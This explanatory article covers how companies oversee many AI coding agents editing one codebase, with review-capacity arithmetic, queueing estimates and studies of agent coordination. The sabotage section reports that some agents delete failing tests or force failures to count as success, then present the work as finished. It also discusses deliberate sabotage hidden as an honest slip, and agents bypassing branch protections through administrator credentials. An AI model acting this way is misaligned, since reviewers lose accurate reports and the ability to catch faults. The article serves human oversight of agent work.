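# Overseeing Many AI Coding Agents That Edit the Same Codebase

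## How many agents come to work on one codebase

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits source files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes to a program, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Software companies now run dozens or even thousands of these agents at once on a single codebase, the source code behind a product. The agents produce changes faster than people can read them. People oversee such a codebase if they can still find out what has changed, judge whether it is sound, and undo it if it isn't.

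The practice has spread fast but unevenly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the company had merged more than 30,000 changes in a single day, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026). *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) counted about 20,000 changes on an average workday at Google between 2014 and 2016, in a codebase with more than 25,000 authors and reviewers, or less than one change per person per day. Yet most projects on the code-hosting site GitHub still show no trace of coding agents, according to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), though an agent that works under its user's own account may leave little trace.

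### The path of one change

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to let customers download their invoices. The engineer describes the feature in a few sentences and assigns the task to an agent.

The agent needs a copy of the code that it can edit without disturbing anyone. Most projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores a project's files and the history of their changes in a repository. Git allows many lines of work to exist side by side as branches. Git's handbook describes a branch as a movable pointer to one saved version of the files. The main branch holds the shared version that everyone builds on and that the company releases. The agent gets a new branch and often a worktree, a separate folder with its own copy of the files and a link to the same history.

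This separation is better at preventing accidents than at confining an agent. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lists checks that block an agent in a worktree from editing files in the main copy. None of these checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still put a file in the main copy unless the permission or sandbox settings stop it.

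Inside its copy, the agent edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and edits again. From time to time it saves a commit, which is a snapshot of the files with an author's name and email address, a message, and a pointer to the previous commit. The pointers link the commits into a history that people later search to find out when a line appeared.

When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its commits into the main branch. Reviewers see a description and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Addy Osmani (2026) describes in *The future of agentic coding* how GitHub's Copilot agent, working unattended, starts a temporary machine, copies the repository, creates a branch, writes and tests the code, opens the pull request and asks for a review. If the reviewer comments that a test is missing, the agent adds more commits.

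A pull request goes through two checks before it reaches the main branch. Continuous integration (CI) builds the program and runs the automatic tests on each proposed change, and then a person decides whether to approve it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the rules a project can turn on, such as requiring a minimum number of approving reviews or approval from the "code owner" of the changed files. Some details matter more when the author is an agent. GitHub lets a change through if a required test has the status "skipped". By default, the rules also don't apply to administrators, so an agent running with an administrator's credentials may be able to bypass them. Where a project requires approvals, the person who assigned a task to Copilot cannot approve the result, so a second person must do it, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

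After approval, Git merges the branch, and the invoice feature becomes part of the shared code. The company then releases the feature by building the program from the main branch and putting it on its servers. Customers can now download their invoices, but if the agent's code doesn't check who is making the request, they can also download other people's.

### The same path with forty agents

Now let the shop's engineers start forty agents on the same morning, each with its own task.

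Creating branches and copying files still work well with many agents. Creating a branch means writing 41 bytes, so forty branches take up almost no space. Copies of the files take up more. One compressed copy of Anthropic's codebase is over 25 GB, and forty would fill a terabyte, but most codebases are far smaller and a company can buy storage. A more likely problem is that people lose track of the work. In February 2026 Willison could not remember which branch, worktree or cloud machine held an entire feature. The code had been in a temporary folder that was wiped in a crash, and Willison recovered it from the agent's session logs.

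Testing scales too, up to a point, because a company can rent more machines. But GitHub's "strict" setting, which is sensible at human pace, can cause many repeated tests when agents finish many changes at once. It requires a branch to include the newest version of the main branch before it can merge. If forty pull requests are ready together, the first merge puts the other thirty-nine out of date. If all the remaining ones update and retest after every merge, the project needs 820 test runs (40 + 39 + … + 1) to merge forty changes. GitHub offers a merge queue for busy branches like this.

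Approval is the step that fails when many agents submit changes. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, from May 2026, describes a ten-minute routine for reviewing one agent's pull request. Reviewing forty would take six hours and forty minutes without a break, and according to the same guide, one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. Some pull requests may also need approval more than once. A project can set GitHub to cancel an approval whenever the diff changes afterwards, and merging a related change into the main branch can be enough to change it. That rule means an occasional second look when three colleagues share a codebase, but with forty agents, reviewers could spend much of the afternoon re-approving what they read in the morning.

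All forty agents started from roughly the same version of the main branch, and none of them can see what the others are writing unless someone has set up a way for them to exchange messages. Human colleagues on a slower project would probably hear about each other's plans before their changes conflicted. But two agents can each write a function for formatting dates, or one can rename a function that another has just begun to use, and the problem doesn't show up until the merge or later.

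Agents can also get in each other's way when they deploy. Smol AI's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* describes six agents with separate assignments, all of which had the authority to deploy. They ended up trying to work out whose version was live and whether another deployment was running. When the developers took that authority away from the agents building features and left it with a single release task, three tasks finished quickly and two became candidates waiting in line. This is one team's anecdote, but the problem seems general, because agents that write code in parallel still have only one live product to change.

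### Who directs the agents

How much any one person can see depends on how the work reaches the agents.

In the simplest arrangement, one person runs several independent agents. *Parallel Agents ❤️ Sapling* (ezyang, 2026) describes three streams of work on one software library: trying it out on a realistic codebase, fixing the bugs and gaps that this exposes, and responding to review comments and test failures on the fixes. Peter Steinberger, whose account Willison quoted in October 2025, ran between three and eight agents, most of them in the same folder, after trying worktrees and switching back. The person knows every task because they wrote them all. Osmani observes that the engineer's effort goes into describing the work beforehand and reviewing it afterwards, with little needed in between. This lets one engineer run many agents, but it also means the engineer doesn't see most of what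 they do.

A second arrangement puts an AI in charge of other AIs. The person gives a goal to a lead agent, which splits it into tasks and hands them to helpers. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents report only to the agent that started them, whereas the members of an "agent team" share a task list and can message each other, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Claude Code Swarms*. The lead also takes over some supervision. A helper can be required to get its plan approved before it edits anything, but the lead, rather than the person, approves it. Helpers also start with the lead's permissions, so a careless permission setting on the lead applies to all of them.

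In January 2026, the company Cursor used this design to run hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser. Planning agents created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. When Cursor announced the result, outsiders noticed that the project was failing its own automatic tests and had no build instructions. Cursor then added instructions, and Willison followed them and got a working browser with visible glitches. The agents had built something real, but the project still needed someone outside the system to try running it, even with a judge agent.

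In most companies, many people each bring their own agents to the same repository, and no one has a full list of the work under way. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) warns that without clear roles people run "fleets of personal AIs on the side", which duplicate each other's work. It recommends a written roster of people and agents, with agents that serve the whole team and have their own credentials and a named job, such as sorting bug reports or managing releases. Some Anthropic staff also limit how much work agents do in a day so that people can keep up with reviewing it, which sacrifices some of the speed they use agents for.

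### Error, drift and sabotage

Three things can go wrong in the code, and a method that catches one may miss the others. The invoice feature can serve as an example of all three.

An honest error is a mistake in a change that was meant to work. For example, an agent leaves out the check that the person downloading an invoice is the customer it belongs to, and the tests pass because none of them tries to download someone else's invoice. GitHub's guide lists missing permission checks as a typical fault of this kind, along with page counts that are off by one and code that fails only under heavy load. An honest error is fairly easy to trace. A specific commit introduced it, repeating the steps usually reproduces it, and a new test can expose it. The agent's log will normally be consistent with an honest mistake too, since the agent was trying to do what the task asked.

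Drift is gradual decline through changes that each look acceptable. Suppose eleven agents each write a slightly different permission check in a separate file. Months later, an engineer tightens the rule in one file, and the other ten keep the old behaviour. GitHub's guide describes how duplication leads to more duplication, because agents look for existing code to imitate and find the duplicates. A reviewer who sees one diff at a time has almost no chance of noticing drift. Detecting it requires comparisons over time, such as how many near-identical functions the codebase holds now and how many it held in spring.

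Sabotage is a change meant to cause harm while appearing legitimate. An agent could leave out an ownership check on purpose, and the diff might be identical to one where it left the check out by mistake. The agent also writes the commit message, the description and very likely the tests, so everything the reviewer ordinarily sees comes from the agent under suspicion. Better evidence tends to come from records of what the agent did while working, such as opening files the task didn't require or running commands it never mentioned. Someone has to keep those records where the agent can't alter them.

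GitHub's guide reports that some agents, when their changes fail the tests, delete the tests or add a command that makes a failure count as success. Such an agent is probably trying to pass the tests, not to harm the product, so "sabotage" would be the wrong word. But it has still disabled a safeguard and presented the result as finished work, and a reviewer can't tell its motive from the diff. GitHub advises blocking any change that weakens the tests until someone justifies it, a rule that doesn't depend on the motive.

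### What review is for

The people in charge need to know who changed what, whether the changes are right, and whether anyone can still check them.

Ordinary tools only partly record who or what made a change. A Git commit has a field for the author's name but no dedicated field for the task, the model, or the person answerable for the result. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that pull requests from three widely used agents (Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex) appear under the name of the developer who started the agent. Tests and reviewers check whether a change is right, but while the tests are passing it is easy to neglect whether people can still check the work. The same study looked at 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and found that only 24.2% had received at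 least one formal review. Small changes in open-source projects may often not need a formal review, but the share was already this low before most of the growth in agent use at companies like Anthropic.

Software could check the code so that people don't have to read it, but whether that would be enough depends on what code review does. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird compared what people at Microsoft expected from review with what happened. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for review, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned minor, low-level slips in logic. Reviews also did more than people expected to spread knowledge of the code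 and keep the team aware of what its members were changing.

One of Google's earliest employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. An author who knows that a colleague must understand the change writes it differently, and after the review at least two people know how it works.

When an agent's pull request merges after automatic checks alone, the team has code that no person has read, even if the code has no faults. After a few months of such merges, the engineers no longer know enough to review changes properly or to step in when something fails. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

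When nobody discusses a change, agents can also lose the reasons for it. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier research at Microsoft which found that discussion in code reviews consists largely of people explaining their design choices. Anthropic's guide to human-agent teams stresses that agents build their understanding entirely from the text that a team makes searchable. If the reasons for a change are never written down, the next agent to edit that code has to guess at them.

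## Working out how much human review is possible

A team that wants people to read its agents' code can calculate beforehand whether those people will have enough time. The calculation uses five numbers: how many agents are running, how many pull requests each one opens per day, how many lines the average pull request changes, how fast a person reads, and how many hours people set aside for reading.

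If each of the online shop's forty agents opens three pull requests a day of 150 lines each, they produce 18,000 lines a day. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 45 hours to read them all. The shop's six engineers can each spare two hours a day. Those 12 hours are enough to review 4,800 lines, or 32 of the 120 pull requests. The other 88 must either wait or be merged without review.

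If each agent produces three pull requests, a team that can read 32 pull requests in full can read all the work of just under eleven agents.

Two hours a day is a generous assumption. Developers at Microsoft spent about four hours a week on review and open-source developers about five, according to earlier research cited in *ReviewRanker* (2023). Before coding agents arrived, the median developer at Google did four reviews a week, and changes were typically accepted in under four hours, according to *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025). Developers may not want to do much more. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which they ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, just under three hours of a 40-hour week. If the shop's engineers reviewed for four hours a week, they could read about 13 of the day's 120 pull requests.

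The amount of code to review is just as easy to misjudge. In the open-source projects covered by *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), the median pull request from Claude Code was about eight times as large as the median from the other groups. Switching to a different agent may therefore change a team's reading load more than doubling the number of agents would. Requiring two approvals doubles the load, as does re-reading every change after a revision.

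### How fast people can read code

The reading speed is the least certain number in the calculation. The figure of 400 lines an hour comes from a study of code reviews at Cisco, published about twenty years ago by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. Reviewers who stayed below 400 lines an hour found more defects than average. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gave a lower figure in its account of the study, reporting that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness fell steeply after about an hour because they got tired.

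The evidence behind these numbers is weaker than their wide use suggests. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* presents the study's conclusions "without explanation of statistical methods" and refers readers to a book for the details. The study's main finding is that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. But some of that pattern would appear even if reviewers missed nothing, because large changes are often full of trivial lines, which reviewers read quickly and which contain few defects.

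Older research suggests a slower reading speed. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) concludes that 100 to 200 lines an hour is suitable, based on results from formal code inspections, in which a team prepared and then went through the code together. In data Russell published in 1991, inspectors found errors equal to 3.7% of the lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. In Basili and Perricone's data, the rate fell from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200.

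Multiplying Russell's detection rates by the speeds gives 5.6, 6.8 and 6.0 errors per hour. So inspectors found about six errors an hour whether they read slowly or fast, and hurrying them mostly reduced the number they found per line. Basili and Perricone's numbers are less consistent, and inspectors may have read the easier code faster. Still, a manager who tries to solve the shop's problem by asking for 1,500 lines an hour probably shouldn't expect inspectors to find many more faults.

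People often read faster than the guidance recommends. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports about 630 lines an hour in one inspection, and 550 and 685 in two earlier rounds. These counts included blank lines and comments, and the inspectors used checklists that directed them to particular parts of the code. GitHub's ten-minute routine for an agent's pull request means reading 900 lines an hour for a 150-line change, which is faster than any of Russell's inspections. Even at that pace, the shop would need 20 hours of review a day and have only 12 available.

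Smaller changes get better reviews, though people disagree about how small they should be. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. It also quotes a developer who gives up on changes longer than 50 lines because "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review."

All of these reading speeds come from code that people wrote. Agents' code could be quicker to read because it is tidy and conventional, or slower because the reviewer can't ask a colleague what they meant. Without better measurements, it is safer to treat 400 lines an hour as optimistic and also do the calculation at 200, which means the shop needs 90 hours of review a day.

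### Why queues grow before reviewers are full

Suppose the shop cuts back to ten agents. They produce 4,500 lines a day, which take 11.25 hours to read. Changes will still wait for days, even though the team has 12 hours a day to read them.

Pull requests arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to review than others. A reviewer who has nothing to review for half an hour at ten o'clock can't save that time for the five changes that arrive at three. A reviewer with plenty of spare time soon clears those changes, but one who is nearly fully booked is still working through them when the next batch arrives.

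Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one reviewer who takes changes in order, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely around an average:

average time from submission to finished review = S / (1 − ρ)

The average time from submitting a change to finishing its review is S / (1 − ρ), where S is the average time one review takes and ρ (rho) is utilisation, the share of available review time that incoming changes use up. On average, ρ / (1 − ρ) changes are ahead of a new one, including the one under review, and each takes S. Adding another S for the new change's own review gives S / (1 − ρ).

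A 150-line change takes 22.5 minutes at 400 lines an hour. For a reviewer with two hours a day, the formula gives these averages:

| Utilisation | Review time that passes before a change is finished | In working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1 hour 53 minutes | 0.9 |
| 90% | 3 hours 45 minutes | 1.9 |
| 95% | 7 hours 30 minutes | 3.8 |
| 99% | 37 hours 30 minutes | 19 |

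Ten agents would keep the shop's reviewers 94% busy. If each reviewer has a separate queue, a change then takes an average of six review hours, or three working days, to get through review. With eight agents, the reviewers would be 75% busy and the average delay would fall by three quarters, to an hour and a half of review time, which is less than one working day.

A shared queue helps a great deal. If any of the six engineers could review any change, the average would be about 50 minutes of review time at 90% utilisation and just under an hour and a half at 95%. But this only works if all six understand all the code. If only two of them know the payment system, changes to payments have to wait for those two, even if the other four are free.

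Agents can also make arrivals more irregular, since an engineer who starts a dozen sessions before lunch may get a dozen pull requests back at about the same time. Kingman's formula, a standard approximation, accounts for this by multiplying the wait before a review begins by the average of two measures of irregularity, one for arrivals and one for review times. Both measures equal 1 in the table, so if bunching raises the one for arrivals to 3, the wait doubles.

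Above 100%, the queue never stops growing, so the average wait can't be calculated. With all forty agents running, the shop falls 33 review hours further behind each day. After a five-day week it has 165 hours of unreviewed code, and the six engineers would need almost fourteen working days to catch up even if every agent stopped.

### One company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of a company running short of review time. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 at an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling engineering productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers call this goal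 the "2×" mandate. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools.

To estimate how AI changed the number of pull requests developers opened, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers aligned each developer's record to their first month of use and measured how their number of pull requests changed. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. A comparison of the company before and after June 2025 would have credited AI with the effects of everything else that changed that summer, and comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading because early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues.

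The main estimates use the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never adopted the tools according to the usage logs. The method assumes that adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues without AI. Flat trends before adoption support this assumption, but developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The average effect of adoption was not statistically significant under one of the stricter estimators.

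Output rose gradually, and the announcement made little difference. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and their output grew with use to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The gain was largest among heavy users, and light users saw none. Across the company, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise happened among all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of that part was due to AI.

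The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The mean was much higher, close to 290 lines in April 2026, because a few very large changes pull it up. The mean is the right figure for calculating review capacity, since the median would have understated this company's reading load almost fivefold.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company's reviews changed as follows:

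| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The extra volume went to quick approvals and automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without any human review.

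An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. But nothing in the data suggests that changes had improved enough to explain why reviewers commented half as often.

Waiting times followed the pattern that the queueing formula predicts until the company sped up merging by sending more changes around the human review queue, including through AI review and automatic approval. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, before that figure fell. Among those that received a human review with comments, though, the figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same author,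 even though they went through no more rounds of revision.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and individual developers' share didn't rise after they adopted AI. The researchers also checked for quick repairs. After accounting for how busy developers were, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

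These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If thinner review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, engineers would probably have reverted more of them. But engineers can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and a missing permission check on invoices can go unnoticed for months. They also repair some faults with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues had no data on production incidents, and they warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss many defects and maintainability problems. The lack of a rise in reverts is even weaker evidence that anyone still understands the code.

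### Waiting times and change sizes elsewhere

This was one company with an unusually strong push towards AI, so larger samples are a useful comparison. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 customer firms of Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company. In the August version of their paper, firms that adopted coding agents produced 23% more pull requests and 30% more lines of code. The number of finished tasks didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, similarly found that large gains in coding shrank before they reached releases, and attributed this to human bottlenecks.

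Chen and Stratton revised their paper in November with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the revised figures, in which pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, as expected with a busier queue. But the review itself also took 58.5% longer, so queueing explains only part of the delay. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which suggests that few firms can run a single queue where anyone reviews anything.

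Reviewers at the typical Jellyfish customer seem to have read more and taken longer, whereas at the company with the mandate a smaller share of changes got a thorough reading. Woodruff had argued that most teams end up rubber-stamping changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the revised paper. The scale of the increase may explain much of the difference. A firm with a third more pull requests can move people from coding to reviewing, but one with three times as many would have to move most of its engineers. Woodruff also points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than average.

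Meta's figures are closer to those of the company with the mandate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, lines per human-authored change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give a figure, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Houck, at the developer-research company DX, reports that the median pull request grew by 64%.

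Developers also describe review as the bottleneck, but their accounts make it sound more thorough. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, describes a November 2026 report for which the magazine LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Pull requests had grown for 67%, and more respondents thought review had slowed down since their teams adopted AI (38%) than thought it had sped up (25%). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up.

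In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. "Manual review" evidently ranges from a close reading to a glance, so a team that counts approvals will overestimate how much code its people have read. Twenty-four percent of respondents said their organisations track no code-review metrics, so those organisations lack the numbers for even the simple sum.

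Buying an AI reviewer doesn't by itself let a team keep up with review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the people under most pressure may have been the quickest to try the tools. Developers found it more useful when the organisation set aside time and people for review, when authors did more of the work before submitting a change, and when reviewers concentrated on the most important concerns.

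## Dividing the work so that agents do not collide

When two agents' changes clash, people have to read more code. A reviewer reads both changes, an agent reworks one of them, and someone then reads the reworked version. The online shop has only 12 hours of review a day, and it can save some of that time by deciding which agent works on what before any of them starts.

Clashes become likely quickly as a team adds agents. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, give a formula for the chance p that at least two of N agents pick the same file, if each picks one of K files at random:

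p = 1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If the shop's code has 400 files, ten agents have an 11% chance of an overlap and forty agents have an 87% chance. Two agents can often edit different parts of a file safely, so an overlap needn't cause trouble. But the formula assumes that agents choose independently, and copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started at the same time and 18 of them named a branch "mvp-game-loop".

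### Separate copies of the code

Giving each agent its own worktree or clone (a full copy of the repository) stops agents from overwriting each other's half-finished files and keeps one agent's broken code from making another's tests fail. The main drawback is the extra computing power required. According to Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor ran several hundred agents on one large machine, each with its own copy, and the disk became the bottleneck when they all compiled the project at once. In a later run, with the project split into many self-contained packages, agents spent far less time waiting for the compiler, and the system worked several times faster.

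Giving each agent its own copy of the code only postpones conflicts until the merge. If two agents have edited the same lines, Git reports a textual conflict and someone has to combine the changes. A semantic conflict is harder to notice because the changes merge cleanly but the combined program misbehaves.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pairs of agents build separate features in the same codebase. In each of its 652 tasks, written for 12 open-source libraries, two agents each built a new feature in their own copy of the code and could message each other. The two features were always compatible in principle, but in 77.3% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions for them conflicted. A pair succeeded if its changes merged and the result passed the tests for both features. A small model resolved trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation,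 so formatting doesn't explain the failures.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each feature had the same independent chance of success, 68.6% for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, so coordination itself seems to get harder as the group grows.

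### Messages between agents

In CooperBench, letting agents message each other reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. But no model completed significantly more tasks with messaging than without it, even though agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

The agents used their messages mostly to settle where each would edit. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file names. But agents can agree on line ranges and still write incompatible code. One pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code would use. When Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures, they attributed 42% to an agent ignoring work its partner had clearly announced, 32% to agents not doing what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication,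 such as unanswered questions.

These agents knew that they had a partner, but agents working for different people may not know of each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 155 tasks, each combining requests from two programmers. In 85 "overlapping" tasks, both requests change the same code. For example, one programmer wants a list sorted regardless of capitalization and the other wants an option to sort it in descending order, so both agents rewrite the same sorting command. In the other 70 tasks, called "connected", the agents write two pieces that have to fit together, such as a function that looks something up and the code that uses the result.

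The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 of the overlapping tasks and 35 of the connected ones. A run counted as a joint success only if the final code satisfied both programmers. The cost column shows how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each setup used, relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Joint success, overlapping | Joint success, connected | Cost, overlapping |
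|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, sending messages freely | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, announcing each change beforehand | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Awareness of each other alone made no statistically significant difference. The best messaging variant, which gave each agent a private inbox, reached 32% on the overlapping tasks but cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent. The drop was similarly large across six other combinations of agent software and open-weight model (one that anyone can download), where the average fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents.

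Weak programming doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers let agents debug against the actual tests, a single agent solved 98% of the overlapping tasks, while two agents, each with its own half of the tests, solved 38%. In 58% of the failures on overlapping tasks, each agent's code worked alone, but no way of combining the two worked.

On overlapping tasks, 88% of the conversations dealt with the contested code and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents tended to check for messages at the beginning and end of their work, so they never read about a third of them and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. An agent that reads a message after it has started editing may already have built on a wrong assumption.

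Naming an owner seems to help more than further discussion. When Mediratta and colleagues showed each agent the other's request, the agents assigned the contested code to one of them in 85% of conversations on overlapping tasks, and joint success rose to 56%. Of the runs with an owner, 61% passed, compared with 29% of runs without one. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of naming an owner, because agents may find it easier to agree on one when the task is easy.

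Having agents take turns worked nearly as well as using one agent and used a similar number of tokens, but the last of forty agents would have to wait for the other thirty-nine. In 23% of hand-offs on overlapping tasks, the second agent also overwrote much of the first one's work, which a reviewer might miss. Showing agents the history of earlier edits increased overwrites across all tasks from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Agents often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. A reviewer who sees unexplained deletions in a diff should find out who asked for the deleted lines.

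### Deciding beforehand who may edit what

A team can also divide up the files before the agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Each task comes with a list of the files it will change and the things it relies on, such as a function or data format. Tasks that would change the same file can't run at the same time. If one task relies on something that another changes, the change has to merge first.

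Suppose the shop has four tasks: rename the permission function, add invoice downloads, change the date format on invoices, and put a banner on the home page. Invoice downloads use the permission function, and the date format is in the same file as the downloads. The planner would run the rename, the downloads and the banner together, and start the date change once the downloads are finished. It would give the agent working on downloads the function's new name at the start and merge the rename before the downloads. For larger sets of tasks, finding the fewest rounds is computationally hard, so Muku's planner puts each task into the earliest round where its files don't overlap with those of another task.

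Muku built a benchmark called NP-Bench to compare this planner against no coordination and against warnings that another agent has touched a relevant file. Across nine scripted scenarios, agents without coordination produced 13 merge conflicts, and the merged code worked only in a control scenario with unrelated tasks. With warnings, there were 12 conflicts and the merged code worked in four scenarios. With the planner, there were no conflicts and the merged code worked in all nine. Warnings helped when one task followed another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning came after the conflicting edit.

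The agents in those nine scenarios were scripts that made the safe edit whenever the planner reassigned them, so the perfect score shows that the planner's assignments were right, but not that real agents would follow them. Muku also wrote the file lists by hand. In an ordinary project, someone has to predict which files a task will touch before work on it starts, and the planner's guarantee holds only if that prediction is right.

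Muku therefore also tested real agents. One agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents and renamed it, while another wrote code that added up invoices. Claude Opus 4.8 produced working code in 15 of 15 runs with the plan, and in none of 15 with no coordination or with warnings. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 produced working code in three of five runs with the plan. But the warning only mentioned that a colleague might be editing the file, while the plan gave the field's new name and format. A prompt warning with the same details might have worked nearly as well.

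In another test, Muku told five agents to leave a file alone, and all five did. With so few runs, the true rate of disobedience could be as high as 43% at 95% confidence. A team can avoid relying on obedience by automatically comparing the files in each diff with the agent's assigned list and blocking any pull request that changes any other file.

If each agent owns whole files, two agents can't edit separate parts of the same file at once. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes a "broker", a program that checks each edit before it reaches a shared folder. It lets edits to separate regions of a file go ahead together, combines compatible ones, queues those that depend on each other and blocks any that it can't classify. Huang tested it on 20 scenarios and claims only that the approach is feasible. The broker doesn't work across separate clones or pull requests, so it wouldn't suit the shop's present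 setup.

### Sixteen agents build a compiler

Agents can also choose their own tasks, as long as they have a way to claim them. Nicholas Carlini describes an early 2026 experiment at Anthropic in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor, although an existing compiler is still needed for the code that runs at one early stage of startup on ordinary PCs.

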